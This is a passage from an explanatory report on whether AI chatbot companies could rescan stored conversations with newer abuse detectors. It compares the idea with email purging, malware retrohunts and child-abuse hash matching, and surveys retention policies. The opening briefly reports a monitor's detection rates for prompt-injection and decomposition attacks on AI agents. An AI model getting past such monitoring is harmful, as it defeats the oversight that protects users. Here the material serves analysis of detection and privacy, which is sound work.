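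When the researchers had the monitor judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injections. A detector can therefore cover different threats if its designers find something the threats have in common. Designers may find this harder to do for violent users than for AI agents, because logs record an agent's actions but only a person's words. Broad signs such as anger at a former employer are also common among harmless people, so a detector that relied on them would produce more false flags.

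### What mistakes cost

The public evidence about mistakes comes mainly from account bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of successful appeals rose from about 3% to about 11%.

These figures are not error rates for detectors, because the company bans accounts for any breach of its rules and most banned users never appealed, whether because they deserved the ban or because they opened another account. Still, the company reversed tens of thousands of bans within six months.

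In mid-2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored the accounts but did not say whether a detector was responsible. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained on OpenAI's forum that users who had appealed at once and lost could not get their accounts back, while those who had waited could. The forum's support team replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that staff had reviewed it by hand, so it may have been justified. But they added that support staff cannot reverse a final appeal decision. A faulty rescan could flag thousands of old chats in one night, and under that rule the users who appealed fastest might be the hardest to help.

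More complaints followed in November. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal, describes a subscriber whom OpenAI banned for an alleged link to another closed account. The subscriber denied ever having another account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. If the subscriber is right, OpenAI made the opposite mistake to the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, where it failed to link two accounts. Another user reported losing access to notes and diaries stored in ChatGPT.

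*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that many of the accounts banned in November had been shared or used to resell access. OpenAI had not given a general explanation when the report appeared, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the bans were mistakes. The report also described an earlier ban that was clearly an error. OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), then apologized and restored the account eleven days later.

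A wrong flag can do harm even without a ban, because a stranger may read a private conversation. In the invented archive, reviewers would open about 500 harmless chats after the slower check, or about 50,000 without it. Some of those chats would be about illness, debt or divorce, and the users would probably never know that anyone had read them.

### Searching with less reading

A company can limit this exposure by having software do more of the sorting. On WildChat, Akpinar and colleagues first screened replies with a classifier that takes little compute, which reduced the number of calls to the language model by 97.1%. They had set the classifier to pass on at least 90% of the relevant replies, and those it rejected were not sent to the language model. In their main test, recall was slightly lower for the two steps together (76%) than for the language model alone (78%). But this screening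 does not reduce the number of people whose conversations the company searches, since the classifier still processes every conversation.

A chatbot company that stores its detector's scores can later lower the cut-off and look up the old chats that now qualify, without processing the text again. Pramod and colleagues kept every score their monitors produced so that other researchers could apply a new cut-off. But a stored score reflects only what the old detector could measure. The man's messages from March would still have low scores, because the old detector never assessed them together.

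Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, preserve more information. The classifier in Akpinar and colleagues' system uses only embeddings, with 3,072 numbers for each reply. A company that had kept embeddings of old chats could train a new classifier and run it on them without reopening the text. Precision would be lower, as with the Replika conversations, where it was 38% without the language model's check. If the company had deleted the text, reviewers could not verify a flag. Embeddings are also not anonymous, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from them.

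Another option is to examine only the chatbot's replies, as Akpinar and colleagues did, partly to limit the use of sensitive text from users. This works well for finding harmful replies but would work less well for finding dangerous users, because a bland answer about how long police take to arrive reveals little about the person who asked.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, and the software groups similar summaries into clusters. Clio discards clusters with too few users, so staff see only descriptions of what larger groups are doing. Anthropic reported using Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke its rules. Anthropic had to trace the cluster back to individual accounts to remove the network, so users'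 privacy also depends on who is allowed to do that.

Clio would be a poor tool for finding the 250 missed threats in the invented archive. They would be scattered among 500 million chats, and a lone person planning an attack would probably not belong to a recognizable cluster. Clio might discard a cluster of only a few people as too small. It is more useful for spotting a new method of misuse that many users have begun to adopt. The company could then build a detector for that method and test it on a small sample of old chats before deciding whether to search the rest.

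## Precedents: delivered email and stored images checked again

Email providers and malware analysts have run new detectors on old material for years, and hardly anyone objects. Companies that store photos are a closer precedent for chatbot companies, because a match in their archives can lead them to give a user's name to the police.

### Email removed after delivery

Microsoft checks business email before delivering it, but some dangerous messages get through. An attachment may contain malware that no detector recognizes yet, or an attacker may replace the harmless page behind a link after the message has passed the filters. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes a feature (ZAP) that removes such messages after delivery.

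Suppose an invoice with an infected attachment reaches an accountant at nine on Monday morning. At noon, Microsoft adds a signature (a pattern that identifies a piece of malware) for that attachment. ZAP detects the update, searches email delivered in the past 48 hours, and moves the invoice from her inbox to quarantine, whether or not she has read it. By default, only administrators can see it there, and she can't release it. If Microsoft had added the signature on Thursday, ZAP would have left the invoice in her inbox because it had arrived more than 48 hours earlier.

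What ZAP does with a message depends on the kind of threat and on Microsoft's confidence. It quarantines messages that are almost certainly phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or money), and by default it moves less certain cases to the Junk folder. It moves spam only if the message is unread, presumably because people who have read a message and kept it may want it. Microsoft announced in *MC1323263* (2026) that from June 2026 ZAP would also search the Deleted Items folder.

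ZAP rescans the mail of people nobody suspects, using signatures that did not exist when the mail arrived. Yet few users object, because the mailbox owner is the attack's intended victim. If ZAP finds something, the owner loses a message, and Microsoft doesn't report the owner to anyone. Mistakes are usually easy to correct, since the owner can move a genuine invoice from the Junk folder back to the inbox. Administrators can open quarantined messages, so the process isn't entirely private, but an employer typically controls its staff's mailboxes anyway.

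### New signatures and old files

Malware analysts search much further back. VirusTotal checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs and keeps copies. VirusTotal's *Retrohunt* describes how analysts can search those copies with a YARA rule, a written description of a pattern, such as a particular phrase together with a sequence of bytes. Standard customers can search three months of files, and others can search twelve. One search covers more than 500 million files in two to three hours.

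Analysts do this to find early versions of an attack they have just discovered, according to VirusTotal's *Advanced hunting*. If they identify a piece of malware in September, a search might turn up a test version from March that no antivirus program had flagged. The older file may contain something the attacker later removed, such as a server address. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Using Retrohunt* describes the same function in Assemblyline, the agency's system for analyzing files.

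VirusTotal limits each search to 10,000 matches. Its archive is about the size of the chat archive in the invented example, so a rule with the same false positive rate as that example's detector would produce five times as many false matches as the limit allows. Analysts can first test a rule on about a million files known to be harmless, which usually takes less than a minute.

That test can quickly identify a bad rule, but even a perfect score can't establish that a rule is good enough for the whole archive. If a rule matches none of a million harmless files, a statistical rule of thumb puts its true false positive rate below about three in a million. That could still mean 1,500 false matches in 500 million files.

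Analysts can tolerate this because a false match takes up only a little of their time and nobody loses an account over it. The person who uploaded a file is often its victim or another analyst. A match also concerns the file, and analysts can check what the file does by running it on an isolated computer.

### Scans that serve somebody else

People object far more when a scan of their email benefits somebody else. After Google launched Gmail in 2004, its software analyzed the text of messages to choose advertisements. Gmail users and people who had written to them sued under federal and California wiretapping laws. Google argued that they had consented, either by accepting its terms or by using a service that obviously processed their messages.

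In September 2013, Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss most of the claims against Google. Google's terms had mentioned screening messages for objectionable content, but Koh found that users who accepted those terms had not necessarily agreed to scanning for advertising. The following March, she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. Some users had learned about the scanning from the news or elsewhere, so a court would have had to examine each person's consent separately. The case ended without a final ruling on whether the scanning was lawful.

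A later lawsuit by people without Gmail accounts led to a proposed settlement under which Google would stop scanning messages for advertising purposes before they reached the inbox, but could still scan them afterward. This would have replaced a live scan with a scan of stored mail, which US wiretapping law restricts less. Koh rejected the proposal in March 2017, partly because the notice did not clearly explain what Google would continue to do. That June, Google announced that it would stop using the content of Gmail messages to personalize advertisements, though it kept scanning for spam and malware.

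In October 2016, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that Yahoo had searched all its users' incoming email for a set of characters that US intelligence officials had supplied, using software it built in 2015. Yahoo's security team found the software within weeks and at first suspected hackers. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned after learning that the chief executive had approved the search.

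The New York Times then reported that the government had obtained a secret court order, and that the characters were a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group. According to the newspaper's sources, Yahoo had adapted a system it already used to find spam, malware and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which did not rule out that it had existed in 2015. The government has not said publicly whether the search identified anyone.

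The software scanned messages live, as they arrived. But if Yahoo did adapt its existing filter, it needed only a new pattern and somewhere to send the results. Users had no way to notice the change. A company that can already rescan its whole archive could add a new target just as quietly, and the search would cover years of past messages as well as new ones.

### How hash matching works

Most scanning for child sexual abuse material relies on hash matching. An exact hash is a short string of characters calculated from every bit of a file. Identical copies have the same hash, but cropping the picture or changing one pixel produces a completely different one. Exact hashes almost never match the wrong file, but offenders can easily evade them.

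A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. The software converts a picture to black and white, shrinks it to a standard size and divides it into a grid. It measures how brightness changes from one point to the next in each part of the grid, which produces a list of 144 numbers. Resizing or slightly editing the picture changes these numbers only a little, so the software counts two pictures as a match if their numbers are close enough.

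The company using the software decides how close a match must be. A looser setting finds more edited copies and also more unrelated pictures, just as a lower cut-off score does for a classifier. Farid has estimated the chance of a false match with PhotoDNA at about one in 50 billion, but such an estimate applies only to a particular setting.

People decide which hashes go on the list. In the United States, this is mainly done by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline. Its analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding the file's hash to the list for companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them. OpenAI uses a list from the child safety organization Thorn, along with material its own staff have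 identified, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

Outsiders can't inspect the pictures behind a list because possessing them is a crime, so they have to trust the organizations that compile it. A mistaken entry could lead to false reports from every company that uses the list.

### Files uploaded before their hash was listed

Suppose somebody uploads an abuse image to a cloud account in March, before any analyst has seen it. In September, NCMEC receives the same image in a report about another person, confirms what it is and adds its hash to the list of known abuse images. If the cloud company checks files only at upload, it will never compare the March copy with the new hash. It may still find the image if the user shares it or uploads it again.

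Otherwise, the company has to rescan its stored files to find it. This can take much less computation than rescanning conversations, because a company that saved a hash of each file at upload can compare those hashes with the new entry without opening any files. If one matches, reviewers would know exactly which file to look at.

The need for such rechecks is probably growing. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) cites a European Commission figure that reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200 times in three years. Hash matching at upload misses new material because it isn't on any list yet. Companies can use classifiers to look for it, but with a higher risk of error.

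Few companies say whether they recheck stored files, and those that describe their practice mostly mention scanning files when users upload or share them. Amazon says that Amazon Photos matches images when users upload them and that people verify the matches. OpenAI says it runs Thorn's classifier on content users upload. In 2019, the New York Times reported that Dropbox, Google and Microsoft's consumer services scanned files only when someone shared them. Apple and Microsoft told Australia's online safety regulator in 2022 that they did not look for abuse material in files merely stored on iCloud and OneDrive.

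Some companies appear to check older communications. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a regulation from July 2026, notes that providers, which it doesn't name, scan communications "using, in some instances, historical data". In Britain, the regulator Ofcom's code of practice expects certain services to apply hash matching to material they already hold as well as to new uploads. That establishes a first check of stored material, which is different from repeating the check whenever the hash list grows.

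NCMEC also sends notices to companies about particular files. It issued more than 172,000 in 2025, and the companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the pictures or videos. A company that acts on such a notice makes a targeted search because it already knows where to look.

### What US law requires

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, but has no duty to monitor its users or search for such material. This freedom to choose whether to search also matters when courts decide whether a company's scan counts as a government search.

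The REPORT Act, which took effect in May 2024, added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offenses companies must report. It also raised the maximum fine to $1 million for a large company that knowingly fails to report more than once. Companies must now preserve the contents of a report for one year after submitting it, up from 90 days.

The preservation rule applies to what the company reported, not to the unflagged files and conversations that a future rescan would search, so deleting those on schedule doesn't violate it. But if a rescan finds an abuse image, the company must report it, even if the user uploaded it years ago. A company can therefore avoid both the work and the duty to report by not rescanning. The statute doesn't require a company to tell the CyberTipline about a conversation about shooting classmates that it finds in a rescan.

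### Report volumes and a million false reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to submit reports, but just over 300 did so that year, and five of them submitted more than three-quarters of the total. More than 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offense had taken place.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it made in the same months of 2025. In its 2025 report on child safety reporting, OpenAI cautions that such figures are not counts of offenders, because it may report the same user or picture several times and sends additional reports on serious cases. The increase could come from more abuse, more users or better detectors. The figures don't separate new uploads from old ones, so they can't show whether any reports came from a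 rescan.

Amazon made by far the largest known mistake. In 2025, it checked billions of publicly available items for known abuse material before using them to train its AI models. The software flagged 1,098,047 items, which Amazon reported to NCMEC. People then reviewed the items and found that 99.60% had been flagged wrongly. Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376 confirmed ones.

This was a bulk search of existing material, but the items came from the public web, so it wasn't a rescan of customers' files. Precision was 0.4%, the same as for the detector working alone on the invented archive. If Amazon checked two billion items, its false positive rate was only about 0.05%. Since the company was looking for known material, it may have accepted matches that were much too loose. It says it has since improved its detection and greatly reduced its false positive rate.

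Nobody outside Amazon could tell at the time that the reports were wrong. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The reports contained nothing that could help identify an offender or a victim. They also distorted the public figures, because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the CyberTipline form. According to a post by a researcher at Stanford CIS, an internet law center, Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and for six months almost nobody knew what that meant.

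Amazon Photos, by contrast, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts after people had verified the matches. In its search of training data, Amazon reported matches before checking them. If it had done the same with customers' files, it could have sent more than a million false reports naming customers.

### A father's medical photos

Human review doesn't prevent every serious mistake. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, his toddler's groin was swollen, and a nurse asked for photos before a video consultation. Mark took them with his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account.

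The pictures were new, so no hash list could have contained them. Google's classifier for unknown abuse material flagged them, and the company disabled Mark's account two days after he took them. He lost his email, his photos and the phone number he had through Google. The company also reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account.

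Google defended its decision partly by citing a video that reviewers found when they looked through Mark's account after the flag. The video, from six months earlier, showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open his account to check, but he thought it was probably an intimate family moment. The video had caused him no trouble until the classifier flagged the medical photos and reviewers, with that flag in mind, saw it as further evidence against him.

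This was a targeted search, and a rescan could lead to many like it. Reviewers who open an account because of one old hit will often find other things that look worse once they suspect the user. Mark had the nurse's request, the date of the consultation and the doctor's prescription to explain his photos to the police, but a chatbot user who is asked about a conversation from last year may have no similar evidence.

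### The EU's temporary permission

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. In December 2020, it began to cover webmail and internet messaging, which left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning them for child abuse. Reports about users in the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. In 2021, the EU passed Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exception that let companies scan voluntarily.

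That exception expired on April 3, 2026. The European Commission had proposed extending it for two years, while Parliament wanted a shorter, narrower extension. In March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*.

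The EU restored the exception with Regulation 2026/1881, published on July 28, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). The exception applies until April 3, 2028, and excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the people in the conversation can read.

The regulation's conditions would tightly limit a rescan. A company must assess how each specific technology affects privacy and consult the data protection authority before using it, with a transitional period for technologies already in use. The company must also publish error figures, and a person must confirm newly found material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. These conditions don't exclude older messages. But the regulation's introduction calls for companies to immediately delete data from a scan that found nothing suspicious, unless they still strictly need it. A company would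 therefore have trouble justifying keeping hashes of everybody's innocent pictures for future checks, although it could recalculate them from messages still in storage.

The regulation doesn't mention chatbots and probably doesn't cover an ordinary conversation with one. It applies to interpersonal communications services, which EU telecommunications law defines as services for exchanging information between a finite number of persons, and a chatbot isn't a person. The regulation may cover the group chats that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025, which let several people talk to each other, unless these count as a minor feature of another service.

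The regulation exempts email and messaging services from a rule that restricts scanning. If chatbots fall outside the regulation, that rule doesn't apply to them either, so companies don't need the exemption to scan chatbot conversations. They still have to comply with the EU's general data protection law. Messaging services were in the same position before December 2020.

Even if the regulation covered chatbots, it would not allow a rescan like the one in the case of the man from March. It permits scanning only for child sexual abuse, not for planned attacks. It also requires that text-scanning software be unable "to deduce the substance of the content" and detect only patterns that suggest abuse. A language model that reads three evenings of conversation and judges what the user intends would not meet that requirement.

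Negotiations on a permanent law have stalled over who may be scanned. Parliament insists that scanning be targeted and approved by a judge, while the Commission and national governments disagree, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). If Parliament prevails, email and messaging services could search a suspect's stored messages but could not rescan everyone's. It is also unsettled whether services may voluntarily scan for new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The next round of talks is due on December 8.

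### Which lessons carry over to conversations

Google was already monitoring emails for one kind of content when Michael Geist compared such monitoring to the reporting of chatbot users. In 2014, Houston police arrested a man after Google found abuse images in his Gmail messages and reported him. The long history of such scanning is a weak argument for rescanning conversations about violence, because the two searches look for very different things.

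Hash matching compares a file with one that people have already examined and judged illegal. If the match is correct, the user has a copy of that file. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as somebody else sending it unasked, but a reviewer can confirm what the file is by looking at it. No analyst could compile a similar list of dangerous sentences. A text detector has to predict what somebody intends, and a reviewer who reads the question from March about police response times still won't know why the man asked it.

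An abuse image is as illegal after a year in storage as it was on the day of the upload, and removing it prevents further copies from spreading, but a violent remark from a year ago may reflect a mood that passed the same evening. ZAP searches only the last 48 hours of mail, which avoids most problems of age and suits phishing because it usually does its damage quickly. A 48-hour search of chatbot conversations on the day of the Tumbler Ridge attack would have missed everything in the shooter's first account, which OpenAI had banned months earlier.

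The comparison works best for the files that people upload to chatbots. If NCMEC adds a hash in September, a company can check pictures that users sent to a chatbot in March against it, and has nearly the same grounds for acting on a match as a photo storage service would. Pictures also make up a large part of the child safety reports about AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI to alter or otherwise work with an abuse file without a text prompt, and more than 30,000 of people combining an uploaded file with text prompts. Only about 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

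A company can match some text in a similar way, such as the exact wording of a prompt that defeats its safeguards. A match would reliably show that somebody had used the prompt, but that person could be an attacker, a security researcher or a curious teenager. To find reworded versions, the company would again need a detector that interprets language.

Mark's case is a closer precedent for rescanning most conversations than hash matching. The classifier had to assess a new picture whose meaning depended on why he took it, and the reviewers didn't know about the nurse's request. Text detectors face this difficulty in almost every case.

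Several safeguards from these older systems would still work for chatbots. A company could test each new detector on conversations it knows to be harmless, as VirusTotal lets analysts do with files, and stop a search that produces more hits than its staff can review. It could follow the EU's example and reassess the effect on privacy for every new detector, so that permission for one search doesn't automatically cover the next. Human review before a report is even more important for text than for pictures, although Amazon's million false reports suggest companies shouldn't skip it for pictures either.

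Restoring what a user has lost is harder. An email that ZAP wrongly moved can go back to the inbox within minutes, and Amazon could withdraw its false reports because they named no customers. But while a company can correct a mistaken report to the police, it can't undo a search of somebody's home. Mark didn't get his account back even after the investigator cleared him.

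## Retention: which conversations still exist to be scanned

A new detector can't find anything in a conversation the company has already deleted. If the man from March had used a service that deletes its logs after 30 days, all three of his conversations would have been gone by the end of April, and the September detector would have had nothing to scan.

A 30-day limit would also have been too short in Tumbler Ridge, where eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The first account's conversations would have disappeared by the end of July 2025. OpenAI evidently kept at least some of them, since Follman later reviewed parts of the chat history from both accounts.

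### Retention periods at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most conversations in personal accounts have no expiry date. OpenAI keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets no fixed period for chats that users don't delete. Different rules apply to developers and businesses that use the models through an API. OpenAI keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default.

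| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them at any time |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal reasons or to combat violations |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | No separate period in its general retention rules |
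| Chats used for training | De-identified copies may outlast the chat; no fixed period | Up to 5 years in de-identified form, if the user allows training |
| Flagged chats | No fixed period | Text up to 2 years, classification scores up to 7 years |
| Business and API data | API abuse logs up to 30 days; some API features store data until the customer deletes it | At least 30 days for the most capable models; other models follow the customer's agreement |
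| Zero data retention | Nothing after the answer, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Available for older models; only a temporary option for the most capable ones |

OpenAI lets qualifying organizations choose how long it keeps their data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. In 2025, Google deleted Gemini conversations from personal accounts after 18 months unless the user chose another period, but it kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

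Under these rules, users largely decide which conversations a rescan can reach. An attacker who worries about being caught can use temporary chats or delete the conversations afterward, while someone with nothing to hide may leave years of chats in place. The stored archive therefore probably contains a smaller share of careful attackers than live traffic does. Not every attacker is careful, though, and the Tumbler Ridge user reportedly told ChatGPT about her own ban.

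Deleting a chat doesn't always delete everything in it. If a ChatGPT user has saved an uploaded picture to the file library, the picture stays there until the user deletes it separately, so OpenAI could still check it against a new list of abuse images after the chat is gone.

OpenAI may also keep information about banned users. When users delete their accounts, OpenAI normally removes their phone numbers after 30 days, but it doesn't promise this for accounts it closed for breaking its rules. A retained number could help OpenAI recognize a banned user who returns, even if it no longer had the conversations that led to the ban.

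A company could run a new detector over de-identified copies of old conversations to measure how often the detector flags them, which would help fill the gap in published tests. The company could not easily act on a hit, because it has removed the link to the account. De-identification is also imperfect, since people often mention their names, employers or towns in the text.

Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged conversations helps with re-review but not with rescanning. If a user deletes a conversation that no detector flagged, the company normally removes it from its systems within 30 days.

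### When only the score survives

Suppose Anthropic's systems flag a conversation in March 2026 and the company keeps the data for the full retention periods. It deletes the text in March 2028 and the classification score in March 2033. For the five years between those dates, it can see that a classifier gave the conversation a high score for violent threats, but it can't read the conversation to find out why.

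The company can still use the score to count how many old flags would have met a stricter cut-off, or to compare one year's scores with another's. If the same account receives a new flag in 2030, reviewers can see from the old score that it was not the first, and they might treat the new conversation as more urgent.

If the company deletes a conversation and keeps only the old classifier's score, it can't run a new detector on the text, and a reviewer can't check whether the classifier flagged a crime story or a real plan. If the company referred the user to the police, it could say only that outdated software had once rated a conversation as dangerous.

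The seven-year period also covers only flagged conversations. If the company lowered the cut-off, it would not find dangerous conversations from several years earlier that had scored just below the old cut-off, unless it had kept those scores for some other reason. OpenAI's API logs can contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and replies, and by default all of these expire within 30 days.

### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

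Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't let an outside company store their clients' information. Zero data retention (ZDR) let them use chatbots anyway, but it meant detectors had to judge each request on its own. In June 2026, Anthropic decided this was no longer safe enough for its most capable models.

From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Nothing changed for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on before they could use the new models. Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together.

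Anthropic deletes retained conversations after 30 days unless a detector has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models and did not want to expose its private test questions. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic said it expected the rule to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but considered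 it essential.

By contrast, OpenAI promised on August 19 to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the system should catch. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a cyberattack. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

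*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, describes the system OpenAI began introducing on September 22. When a classifier flags an exchange or the system samples one, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is stored, but no copy of it. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with its own key alone.

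When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it, and can show OpenAI the conversation if it wants to appeal.

The two companies' retention policies were more alike than their announcements suggested. An OpenAI customer with "zero" data retention (ZDR) may now have to store some exchanges for 30 days, though in its own storage. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. Under one alternative, Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read content that classifiers have flagged, but only when reasonably necessary to investigate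 or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic then moved toward OpenAI's position. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plans the day after OpenAI's announcement, and in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Businesses can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but it sends its alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to handle those alerts.

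Customers can choose these features separately. While it phases in the system, Anthropic lets some eligible businesses use its most capable generally available models with ZDR for internal applications. Its real-time classifiers still check these businesses' requests.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
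| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or in the cloud provider's environment for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| What the system keeps | All prompts and replies | Flagged or sampled exchanges | Activity data for monitoring |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer can manage its own, so that OpenAI's key alone is not enough | The customer, if it chooses this |
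| What reaches the provider | Conversations, which approved staff can open in limited circumstances | Alert category and severity | Not specified; alerts go to the customer |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, though OpenAI decides whether to act | The customer |
| Can a later detector search older data? | Yes in principle, for 30 days | Not specified; at most the flagged or sampled exchanges | Not specified |

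### Whether later detectors could read the stored data

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its announcement whether a newly released detector would rescan data that customers already hold. Rescanning may be technically possible, because the providers' software must be able to decrypt conversations to check them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may still be able to see a conversation even if the company promises that its employees can't.

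With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI could use its index to find the records from the past 30 days and run a new detector on them. For exchanges that a classifier had already flagged, this would be an automated second review. The detector could find threats that the earlier software had missed only in the random sample of the other exchanges. If that sample contained 1% of them, a perfect detector would find about 1% of the missed threats, because OpenAI would have no record of the rest.

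Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may preserve more, since it analyzes a "rolling window" of traffic, but Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is. Help Net Security notes that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spreading requests over time. Accounts of the storage rules also differ. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes the same 30-day requirement as before, while The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer kept a year of data, a later detector could in principle search all of it, but Anthropic would still need access to the customer's storage and keys.

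Updating the detector may be difficult in a system that keeps data from the provider's staff. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges. The talk covers remote attestation, which lets a customer verify which program is running on a distant computer. If the customer has approved one version of a detector, they can notice if the provider replaces it with one that looks for something new. This would protect customers against an unannounced change of target, like the one Yahoo reportedly made to its email filter, but it could delay an urgent rescan.

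None of this affects the man from March if he uses a personal account, because Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, as Axios notes. His chats stay on OpenAI's servers until he deletes them, and OpenAI can search them without a new storage system.

### The argument for keeping more

The case for longer retention is that future detectors will probably recognize threats that today's detectors miss, so deleting a conversation may destroy evidence of a threat nobody has noticed yet. In the invented archive, the company found 15 missed threats instead of 180 when it deleted all but the newest twelfth of the year's chats.

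The benefit of keeping conversations longer depends partly on how often detectors improve. Suppose a company releases a better detector every six months. If it keeps conversations for 30 days, it can rescan only about a sixth of the conversations held since the previous release. Keeping them for 90 days raises the share to about half, and six months raises it to all of them. Keeping them even longer helps only if a later detector catches something that earlier rescans missed.

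By then, the conversation is more than six months old, and the user may have carried out the plan or abandoned it. Old conversations can still be useful, though. In the Tumbler Ridge case, even a six-month limit would have deleted the first account's conversations before the attack. But that account had already been flagged, and a longer retention period for flagged cases would have preserved its conversations without keeping everyone else's.

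A company that kept more ordinary chats would still miss many of the people most likely to hide something, because they could delete their chats. To search those too, the company would have to keep conversations that users had asked it to remove, which would take away one of the few controls users have over the archive.

Longer retention also gives people more opportunities to misuse the archive. The Next Web reports that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026, after police had abused its data in dozens of cases.

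### Storage limitation and the risk of a breach

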